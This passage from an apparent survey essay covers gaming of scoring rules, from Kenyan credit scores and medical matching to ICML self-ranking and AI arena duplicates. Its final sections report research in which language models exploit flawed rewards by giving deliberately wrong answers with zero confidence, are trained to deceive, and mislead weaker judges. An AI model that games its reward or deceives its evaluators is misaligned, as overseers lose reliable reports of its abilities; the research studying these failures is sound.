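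No instrument measures how well a market trader would use extra money, but the trader's neighbours may have a good idea. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested this in the Indian state of Maharashtra in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*. Community members ranked local entrepreneurs, and a lottery then decided who received a cash grant.

The lottery matters because neighbours might give high ranks to people whose businesses are already doing well. Comparing winners and losers with similar ranks shows what the money achieved. On average, the extra capital earned 9.4 percent a month, but the estimates for entrepreneurs ranked in the top third were between 24 and 30 percent. If the thirds were equal in size, the other two thirds averaged between a gain of 2 percent and a loss of 1 percent, and nearly all the benefit of the grants came from people their neighbours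 had ranked highly.

A charity that used such rankings to choose recipients would give the neighbours a reason to lie. Hussam and colleagues found that people distorted their predictions when doing so could influence who got the money, and that simple mechanisms could restore the incentive to be truthful. This is encouraging for peer reports because the mechanisms had to overcome a real motive to favour someone.

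### Pricing manipulation in Kenya

Rankings by neighbours have to be collected again in every new community. Many Kenyan lenders instead score applicants automatically from their phone use. At the time of the next trial, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Applicants have an incentive to game these scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's approval rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

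Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a scoring method designed to account for manipulation before it happens. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded when they called, texted and used other apps. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings a week (about $10) if the app guessed that they had some trait, such as a high income. The researchers could check most guesses against a survey participants completed when they joined.

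The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, and in others a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. In the model, changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person ½cd² cents, so someone who earns β cents per action does best to change it by β/c actions a week.

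The estimated value of c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of one cent per action should produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Calls received were even harder to increase, with a c of 1.11. People also differed in their ability to manipulate, with those at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, inflated data is misleading because of these differences.

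An ordinary scoring rule uses the weights that best fit people's behaviour before they had a reason to change it. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose the weights that minimize the average of

[y − α − Σₖ βₖ(xₖ + βₖ/cₖ)]².

Here y is the payment the person ought to receive, α is a constant, xₖ is the natural level of behaviour k, βₖ is its weight and cₖ is this person's cost of changing it. The last fraction is the manipulation that the weight will cause. Since the designer doesn't know each person's costs when scoring them, the method averages over the range of costs found in the experiment. The method follows the theoretical advice to commit to smaller weights on data that people can inflate.

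The ordinary rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call made and nothing for each text received. It deducted 0.11 for each text sent, and 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening. By the formula, the ordinary rule's deduction for texts sent would lead a typical person to send 11 fewer a week, and the robust rule's would lead them to send three fewer.

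### What disclosure cost

In the last stage of the trial, some participants learned only which trait would earn money. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Without the formula, people often guessed wrong, and 61 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the opposite direction to the one rewarded. With the formula, 75 percent went in the rewarded direction, though many individual estimates are imprecise.

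The table shows the typical error in the payments, measured as the root mean squared error across all traits. The last column shows what the researchers' model predicted for a disclosed rule.

| Scoring rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed | Predicted error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | $7.78 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.02 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent. A lender that switched from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one would see error rise by only 9.3 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, as revised in 2020, put this increase at about 8 percent. The robust rule's own error was 11 percent higher when it was disclosed than when it was secret.

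When both rules were public, the robust one had an 11 percent smaller error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the income rule alone, the advantage was 5 percent and could easily be due to chance. The model correctly predicted which rule would do better, but people manipulated the ordinary rule much less effectively than the model implied. A designer who relied on the model alone would have greatly overestimated the benefit of switching to the robust rule.

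None of the rules was very accurate. In the first week, a regression on ten phone behaviours explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so the payments would have been well off target even without gaming. The choice of traits may also have favoured the robust method. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they selected traits partly because the two methods produced clearly different rules for them. This criterion was not in their registered plan, and they acknowledge that the selected traits may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. The robust method's average advantage would probably be smaller for traits chosen at random.

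Measuring manipulation costs by experiment is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on the guesses still did much better for income than the ordinary rule, but made almost no difference for intelligence.

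### Time, learning and collusion

The Gujarat trial lasted two years, which is long for an experiment, but an auditing system has to work for much longer. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken if the engineering colleges began to collude with the auditors. Plants under the new rules could still offer bribes, and the one-in-five chance of a repeat reading helps only if the people who take it are honest. However, a permanent system might work better than the trial because auditors would lose more future income if caught lying.

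Auditors seemed to learn during the trial. Those who had recently faced a repeat reading reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected any checks. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative. If the pattern is real, the checks also improved reporting in the comparison group, so the trial slightly underestimates their effect.

In Kenya, each challenge lasted one week, and nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a secret version of it. This design kept the comparison between secret and disclosed rules clean, but it also prevented the kind of learning that real borrowers can do. The fraudster in the Bloomberg story, for example, had studied the lender's decisions for several months.

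Lenders also learn, usually by refitting their rules to new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with the costs they had measured. After about four rounds, the refitted ordinary rules did nearly as well as the robust ones, but further rounds made them worse. The rule for intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any refitting.

The robust method also treats each person's phone use as independent of everyone else's. Two borrowers who agreed to call each other every evening could both raise their counts of calls made and received more easily than the model assumes. Neighbours who rank one another have even better opportunities to collude, because they know each other and can agree on a ranking in advance. If a charity returned every year, they could also take turns at the top of the ranking.

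## Records of evaluation systems in use

Unlike most field experiments, admissions systems run for decades. They decide careers, and usually come with repeated official advice to be honest.

### Misreporting in strategyproof matching

Many admissions systems use deferred acceptance. Applicants rank programmes, programmes rank applicants, and a computer sends each application to the applicant's first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, whose applications go to their next choices. A programme can still drop someone it has kept if a better applicant arrives later. Applicants rejected by their first choice are therefore considered by their second choice as if they had ranked it first, so they lose nothing by first listing a programme that is unlikely to accept them.

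Researchers usually can't tell whether applicants have ranked their options honestly. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found an exception in Israeli graduate admissions in psychology, which adopted deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and the rankings stayed secret, so hardly anyone could have preferred the version without the money.

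In 2014 and 2015, applicants submitted 704 ranked lists that included the unfunded version of a place also offered with funding. In 137 of these lists (19.5 percent), the applicant ranked the unfunded version above the funded one or left the funded one out. Every official email and letter to applicants had included a warning that misreporting their preferences could only hurt them.

Seventy-three applicants entered both the funded and unfunded versions of a programme and put the unfunded one first, so the trouble of making a second entry does not explain their choice. Among 289 lists that covered several such programmes, 24 showed a preference for funding at one programme but not at another. That is hard to explain by a general attitude to scholarships, though a few people may dislike them for private reasons.

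Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely as the rest to make this mistake. Most of the mistakes probably did no harm, since the system filled only 60 funded places in the two years, but Hassidim and colleagues conclude that some applicants lost scholarships. The master's scholarships ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year.

The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, because nobody can detect an applicant who ranks a safe programme above a favourite. In a telephone survey of 292 applicants, 59 said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they truly preferred it, and only 18 of these had also misranked funding. The survey also missed many cases, since only 29 of the 53 respondents who had misranked funding admitted it.

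A much larger test comes from Hungary, where about 100,000 people apply to university each year. They can apply for the same course with or without a tuition waiver, and adding the waiver version costs nothing. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11 percent of applicants left out the waiver version. Between 12.3 and 18.7 percent of these mistakes changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600. The average cost across all the mistakes was therefore roughly $800 to $1,200.

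An earlier draft, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, finds that these mistakes were more common among applicants with weaker school records, who are less likely to win a waiver, and among those from better-off families, who have less need of one. After the government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences in 2012, mistakes in applications to those fields more than quadrupled. The same applicant was also more likely to leave out the waiver for a course where waivers were harder to get.

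Applicants seem to leave out options they don't expect to get. This is harmless when they judge their chances correctly, but at least one in eight of those who gave up a waiver misjudged them. The unclaimed waivers went to applicants who, on average, came from poorer families. Many of these applicants had applied only for funded places, so more people went to university.

The American system for assigning new doctors to hospitals has used a version of deferred acceptance since the early 1950s. The version used since 1998 was designed so that students could safely report their true preferences. According to simulations, at most nine of the 20,000 or more students in a year could have gained by misreporting. In *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones (2016) surveyed students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the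 results. Of 561 students, 17 percent said their list was not their true order of preference.

Only 5 percent gave strategy as their reason for misreporting. Most of the others cited concerns such as family or location. Economists count these as part of a person's preferences, so by their definition these students may have been honest. Strategic misreporting was more common among men, students with lower grades and applicants to competitive specialties, though Hassidim and colleagues note that the differences by grades and specialty were not statistically significant. The survey doesn't measure the harm from misreporting, and it relies on students to admit it. Even so, the 5 percent suggests that some students still believed strategic misreporting would help them, despite decades of experience and advice.

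These errors also mislead anyone who uses the rankings as data. If applicants leave out popular schools because they expect to be rejected, those schools look less popular than they are. Shorrer and Sóvágó point out that where children have priority at nearby schools, a researcher who treats the lists as true preferences will overestimate how much families care about distance.

### Scores and sales near a cut-off

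In matching, some people misreported even though the rule was sound. Many other systems give people a real reason to game them, and a fixed cut-off makes the gaming visible. New York State's Regents exams, which students must pass to finish high school, are a well-known case. A score of 65 was an important pass mark, and for years teachers marked the exams of students at their own school.

Students can't aim for an exact score, so without manipulation the number of students at each score should change gradually. Suppose 1,000 students would naturally get each score from 60 to 69. If only 600 get each score from 60 to 64, and the missing 2,000 appear at the cut-off of 65 or just above it, then someone has raised 40 percent of the scores that fell just short. Economists call this pile-up *bunching*. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff studied the exams in New York City and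 estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 percent of the scores near the cut-offs.

Bunching shows how many scores somebody changed, but not which ones. It can also have innocent causes, such as the way examiners convert raw points into final scores. The best evidence therefore comes from changes in the rules. Schools used to re-mark papers that had narrowly failed, which gave teachers a chance to find the missing points. The state ended this practice in 2011, and the city then moved marking away from the students' own schools. The bunching shrank after the first change and disappeared after the second.

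School ratings and teacher bonuses don't seem to explain the inflation, so many teachers were probably trying to help their students, though they helped only some of them. Dee and his co-authors estimated that an inflated pass raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10, perhaps because stronger students, had they failed, would have learned the material properly before moving on.

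In a 1998 paper, Paul Oyer found that manufacturers' sales tended to rise at the end of the financial year and fall at the start of the next. Companies end their financial years in different months, so he could separate the effect of annual sales targets from that of the seasons. This bunching of sales fits the theory of threshold contracts, but company totals don't show whether salespeople worked harder, offered discounts or only moved the dates of deals.

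In a 2014 paper, Ian Larkin studied records of individual deals at a large software company, where the commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. He found that salespeople gave larger discounts in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more, and that this mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue.

Prediction markets also create cut-offs, since a bet on whether the temperature will pass some level can depend on a fraction of a degree. The suspected tampering with the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport stood out because it produced unexpected spikes, but a smaller change on a day when the temperature was already near the cut-off would be much harder to notice. A market could settle such bets on the median of three stations, so that a cheat would have to heat two thermometers. This would not protect bets on which words a speaker will say, since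 the speaker can choose to say them.

### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors often know which of their papers is best, but simply asking them how good their papers are tempts them to exaggerate. Machine-learning conferences could benefit from what authors know. ICML, one of the largest, received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had papers reviewed twice in 2021, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time.

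Under the Isotonic Mechanism, which Weijie Su proposed in 2021, authors with several submissions rank them before the reviews arrive. The conference then adjusts the review scores to agree with the ranking, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Suppose an author's four papers receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranked the third paper above the second. The corrected scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3, because averaging the two out-of-order scores is the smallest change that removes the conflict.

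Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proved that an author does best by ranking their papers honestly if the author knows the papers' true order, the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, and the author's payoff is the sum of U(r) over the papers, where r is a paper's corrected score and U is a convex function that never decreases. Convexity means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Su also proved that a question can elicit the truth from every such author only if it consists of comparisons between pairs of papers. A ranking is the most detailed question of this kind.

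Convexity matters because a false ranking makes the conference average scores that an honest ranking would leave separate. Suppose two papers deserve scores of 8 and 4 and the reviewers make no errors. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while a reversed one turns both into 6. If U(r) = r², the total utility is 64 + 16 = 80 with the honest ranking and 36 + 36 = 72 with the reversed one. Su defends the convexity assumption by pointing out that a best-paper award does far more for a paper than a small step up from a poster to a talk.

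But many authors mainly want to get papers accepted. If the conference accepts papers with a score of at least 6, the honest author in this example gets one paper accepted and the liar gets two. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) shows that an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones should rank the outstanding one last. With scores of 9, 5, 5 and 5, this raises the three weak papers to 6, and the conference accepts all four.

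The trick backfires if the outstanding paper gets only 7, because all four papers then end up at 5.5 and the conference rejects them. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) simulated an author with two papers and such a cut-off, and found that a reversed ranking could raise the expected number of acceptances but carried a significant risk of having both papers rejected. It suggests that most authors would not take this risk, but that is a guess about their psychology.

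Zhang and colleagues propose a different rule, under which the conference reviews an author's papers in the order the author ranked them. In the simplest version, it reviews the next paper only if it accepted the previous one, so an author who ranks the best paper last may never get it reviewed. Ranking honestly is the best strategy for anyone who values accepted papers and doesn't prefer worse ones. In simulations based on data from another conference, ICLR, a version of the rule reduced reviewing by about 20 percent. Because one unlucky review in the simplest version can prevent all lower-ranked papers from being reviewed, Zhang and colleagues also designed gentler versions in which an author's good scores build up credit.

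### The ranking experiments at ICML

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers contain useful information in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*. They surveyed authors just after the 2023 submission deadline, and 1,342 of them ranked 2,592 papers. The researchers then took one review score per paper at random, corrected it using the rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 19 to 23 percent, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

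For 42 percent of authors, the paper they ranked lowest received a review score at least as high as the one they ranked highest. Some of these mismatches may reflect errors by the reviewers rather than the authors. In a later analysis of the same rankings, papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top-ranked papers.

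Authors had been told that their rankings would not affect any decision, so all of this is evidence about what they know, not whether they would be honest under pressure. Only 59 percent said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted.

In 2026, ICML let authors' rankings of their own papers affect the review process for the first time, though only indirectly. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference compares each paper's corrected score with its original score and sorts papers into a few groups by the size of the difference. The area chairs, who oversee the reviews, see the group but not whether the authors rated the paper higher or lower than the reviewers did. They can then recruit another reviewer or check the existing reviews. Taking part is optional, and the scores stay the same if an author ranks all their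 papers as equally good.

The truthfulness theorem that Su and Su cite in support of the policy doesn't fully apply to it. When several co-authors rank the same paper, the conference averages the corrected scores from their rankings. This method reduced error the most in the 2023 data, but Su and colleagues had noted that it doesn't generally guarantee honesty. Two slightly less accurate methods do guarantee it under certain conditions. The theorem also assumes that authors care about their corrected scores, whereas at ICML a ranking only draws attention to a paper. Authors are probably less tempted to lie as a result, since a second look can hurt a paper as easily as help it.

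Su and colleagues accept in their May 2026 rejoinder that authors might favour papers on which they are first author, that a professor might promote a student's paper, and that people could learn to exploit the system over several years. They also respond to the complaint that prolific authors benefit most. The correction reduced the error from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers, and from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers. Splitting long lists by topic narrows this gap and still reduces the overall error by about 21 percent. A randomized experiment on the effect of list length was under way at ICML 2026, with results expected later in the year.

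Awards may suit the mechanism better than acceptance decisions. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes using authors' rankings of their own papers to help choose the best papers. An author who hopes for an award has little reason to rank their strongest paper below their others. In 2023, authors had ranked three of ICML's six award-winning papers, and each of the three was ranked first by one of its authors.

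### Extra entries in AI model arenas

An author can at least not submit the same paper twice. Companies that build AI models can do something similar on public ranking sites such as Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena. Users there see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a quality R for each model, assuming that model j beats model k with probability

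e^(Rⱼ) / (e^(Rⱼ) + e^(Rₖ)),

and ranks the models by their estimates. The contest is close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model beat the twentieth only 58 percent of the time, so a little luck in the votes can move a model several places.

In 2025, Singh and co-authors submitted identical copies of a model to the live site, and one copy ranked several places above another. Their margins of error overlapped, as they should for identical models, but the site's ranking didn't allow ties. The test doesn't show how much a company would typically gain from submitting copies.

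Hays and colleagues found that copies help because each one collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. A company that enters five copies raises its chance to 5 in 14, or 36 percent. A copy also changes the competition for every other model, which could help or hurt its owner, but they proved that this effect is small when there are many models and votes. In that case, another copy helps whenever the model has a realistic chance of coming first and its owner isn't already sure to win.

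The estimated gains come from a simulation of new votes that used Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026, as the models' true qualities. A single extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average in the specialized rankings, such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. Gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which has more votes per pair, and almost zero for the very best and worst models. The simulation assumes ideal voting, and nobody has measured how many companies submit copies to raise their models' rank.

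The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, borrows the idea of self-ranking from ICML. Each company ranks its own models before their scores are known. If a model then scores higher than one the company ranked above it, the site lowers the higher score to match the lower one. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model, and the one it ranked first scores 1,210 while the other scores 1,230. Under the current rules, the company's best score would be 1,230. Under the new rule, the second copy's score falls to 1,210, so the company does no better than if it had entered only the first.

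Averaging the scores, as the Isotonic Mechanism does, would not be enough. Both copies would get 1,220, so the company would still gain from the second copy's luck and lose nothing when the first copy scored higher.

Hays and colleagues proved that under their rule a company can gain only a little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, and that the possible gain shrinks as the numbers of votes and models grow. The guarantee is only approximate because a copy still changes the competition for other models. In the simulations, the average gain from copies was close to zero, though a few models rose by up to two places. The final ranking was also more accurate than under the current system, unless the companies ranked their own models very badly.

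The rule doesn't always make those rankings honest. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open one, but cares most about topping the list of open models. If it honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open one's score. The company therefore has a reason to rank the open model first. The site can prevent this by applying the correction separately within each list, but then two models may appear in different orders on different lists.

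Singh and co-authors had also criticized Arena for letting companies test many versions in private and publish only the best. Arena replied that if one company chooses to submit more tests than another, that doesn't make the system unfair to the second. Hays and colleagues think private testing can be useful as long as Arena collects fresh votes after a model's public release, because private tests help companies rank their own models correctly.

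The guarantee from Hays and colleagues covers a contest in which all the models enter at once, but a real arena accepts new ones all the time. A company could enter a copy of its model, wait for the score, and, if the score was disappointing, enter another copy and rank it above the first. It could repeat this until one copy scored well by chance, and Hays and colleagues have not yet found a rule that prevents it.

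## Experiments with language models as the scored agents

In a model arena, the company that enters a model is the agent, but a language model can also be the agent, because developers train models on scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score shapes behaviour as pay does, even if the model has no goal of scoring well and no information about the scoring rule.

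For a model trained on its scores, incentive compatibility is a claim about which behaviour training favours. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes honesty under an incentive-compatible rule as a local optimum. If honesty earns the highest average score, small changes to an honest model only lower its score, so training leaves it honest. But a dishonest model won't necessarily become honest, because a model learns only from what it tries during training, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes about stated confidence. A model that always claims 90 percent confidence never produces the 60 percent that would have scored better. For the same reason, a model trained on a bad rule may never learn to game it.

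Some assumptions that fail with people are easier to meet when a language model is trained on the score. Training raises the average score, so it is roughly risk-neutral, and nobody has to explain the rule to the model. Developers can also describe a payment rule to a model that is already trained and ask it for a report. This is closer to a laboratory experiment with people, because the model has to work out which report earns the most.

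### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. A guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", which earns nothing. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way.

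Their remedy is to deduct points for errors, as some school exams do. If the designer wants answers only when the model's confidence is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75 percent, that is 3 points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Answering at 70 percent confidence loses 0.2 points on average, and answering at 80 percent gains 0.2. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at 67 percent, but its formula gives 3.)

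Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, because otherwise which model is best depends on an unannounced penalty. They also want the established tests to adopt the penalty, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence while most other tests still rewarded guessing. They base their case on theory and the survey of tests, and don't measure how much hallucination the grading causes. They also show that some errors arise before any grading. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to imitate the text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

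### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A designer can avoid choosing a single threshold by having the model state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence q. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

This is the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty with a random threshold. Suppose the designer draws t with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more likely, and counts the answer only if q is above t. The average score is

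∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −q² for a wrong one.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that other ways of weighting the thresholds also produce rewards that make honest confidence optimal.

If the model honestly reports a confidence of p, its expected reward is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that this answer is right. Othman and Sandholm's payment for choosing between advertising campaigns has the same form, with campaigns in place of answers.

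Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Brier term. They trained one version on questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information, and another on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error on the kind of question used in training and on other kinds.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | Calibration error, other kinds |
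|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Paragraphs | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, training for correctness alone left models worse calibrated than before training, which supports Kalai and colleagues' argument.

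The improvement is less impressive than a calibration error of 0.03 suggests. On the paragraph questions, the model trained only for correctness reported near certainty for almost every answer, and its Brier score was 0.37. Training with the Brier term lowered the score to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 62 percent confidence would have scored about 0.24. Most of the gain could therefore have come from learning the overall success rate, and only a little from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

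The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. When the model rewarded only for correctness was asked to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.16 in mathematics and from 0.18 to 0.08 in programming. Accuracy was lower by 2.4 percentage points in mathematics and 2.8 in programming, but each difference is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain them. The model also used only a handful of confidence values, and correct and incorrect answers often shared the same one. A user who wanted to accept only the more confident mathematics answers could choose from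 only 15 cut-offs.

Their alternative calculates confidence from the relative probabilities the model gives to two reserved symbols, rather than asking the model to write down a number. Training then corrects the calculated confidence directly. This method was more accurate and better calibrated than the others in both fields, and it offered hundreds of cut-offs. It replaces the incentive for an honest report with a direct correction, which a designer can apply to a model but not to a person.

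### Rewards that teach wrong answers

The Brier score is a bad reward on its own when the model also chooses the answer. A model that is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence has an expected score of −p(1 − p). It can get the maximum score, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell below 0.1 percent on all four of their datasets. Training on the logarithmic score had the same effect.

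Adding a point for correctness fixes this only if the confidence term is small enough. If the designer doubles the Brier term, an honest model's expected score is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), where p is its probability of being correct. This is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores zero, so it scores higher on average than an honest answer to any question the model would probably get wrong. With an undoubled logarithmic term, the same problem arises when p is below about 65 percent.

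On paragraph questions with missing information, the doubled Brier term had roughly the effect the formula predicts. Accuracy was 53 percent on easy questions and 10 percent on hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 percent when models were trained for correctness alone. By the end of training, a model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the single Brier term, accuracy was about the same as under correctness-only training.

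On other data, training followed the incentives less closely. The doubled term made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems, although the model got only about a third of the hard ones right and could have gained by giving up on many of them. On another set, accuracy fell to almost zero even on easy problems. The correctness-only model had solved 53 percent of those, so the model with the doubled term must have given up on some problems where trying would have raised its score.

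Tan and colleagues found that scoring rules affected models differently even though an honest report is optimal under all of them. Rules with a heavier penalty for overstating confidence generally made models less overconfident, but one such rule also cut accuracy on the easy problems in the second mathematics set from 53 to 33 percent.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools such as web search, suggests that one source of trouble may be that correct and wrong answers both earn zero under the single Brier term when their confidence is 0. The paper proposes giving every correct answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero, so that a correct answer always earns more.

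### Peer prediction between models

All of these rewards require a known correct answer, which may not exist for the hardest questions. A developer can ask another model to judge the answers, but a stronger model may learn to mislead its judge. Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction instead. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question, and another model, the *expert*, estimates how likely each participant's answer is. A participant's score is the average over the other participants and the experts of

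log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer).

If seeing Ann's answer doubles the expert's probability for Ben's answer, Ann earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it halves that probability, she loses the same amount. When the expert's probabilities are right, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which is the quantity that Kong and Schoenebeck's method rewards. The expert only has to predict answers, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

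The main training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then tried to restore its truthfulness without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on a model judge's verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

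This training used a fixed set of answers, most of them from honest copies. The damaged model could not search for new answers that would fool the expert, as it could in repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. The result shows that the score can identify useful training examples, but it is weak evidence that the score would withstand sustained attempts to exploit it.

### Weak experts and strong participants

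Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to compare models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, larger Llama models tended to score higher than smaller ones, across sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But the correlation between average score and accuracy varied widely by field. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Another test measured how well the scores distinguished honest participants from copies instructed to deceive. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The pattern also appeared with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

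Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, so testimony makes little difference. A weak juror relies on testimony, so an honest witness helps a lot and a liar does a lot of damage, which makes the two witnesses' scores easier to tell apart.

The same reasoning suggests that peer prediction works poorly when the expert is about as capable as the participants. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. Such correlations are low partly because correctness is all or nothing, but the negative sign means that wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. A developer should therefore first test possible experts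 on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

### Shared beliefs and collusion

The basic theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honesty is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. Models trained on different data may not share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues proved an approximate version for models whose priors are independent draws from the same population. With enough participants and experts, this version limits the gain from lying to a small amount ε. For four possible answers, modest disagreement (a combined bound of 1 in their formula) and ε = 0.1, about 720 participants and 720 experts are enough for the guarantee to hold with 95 percent probability. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its success doesn't follow from this theorem.

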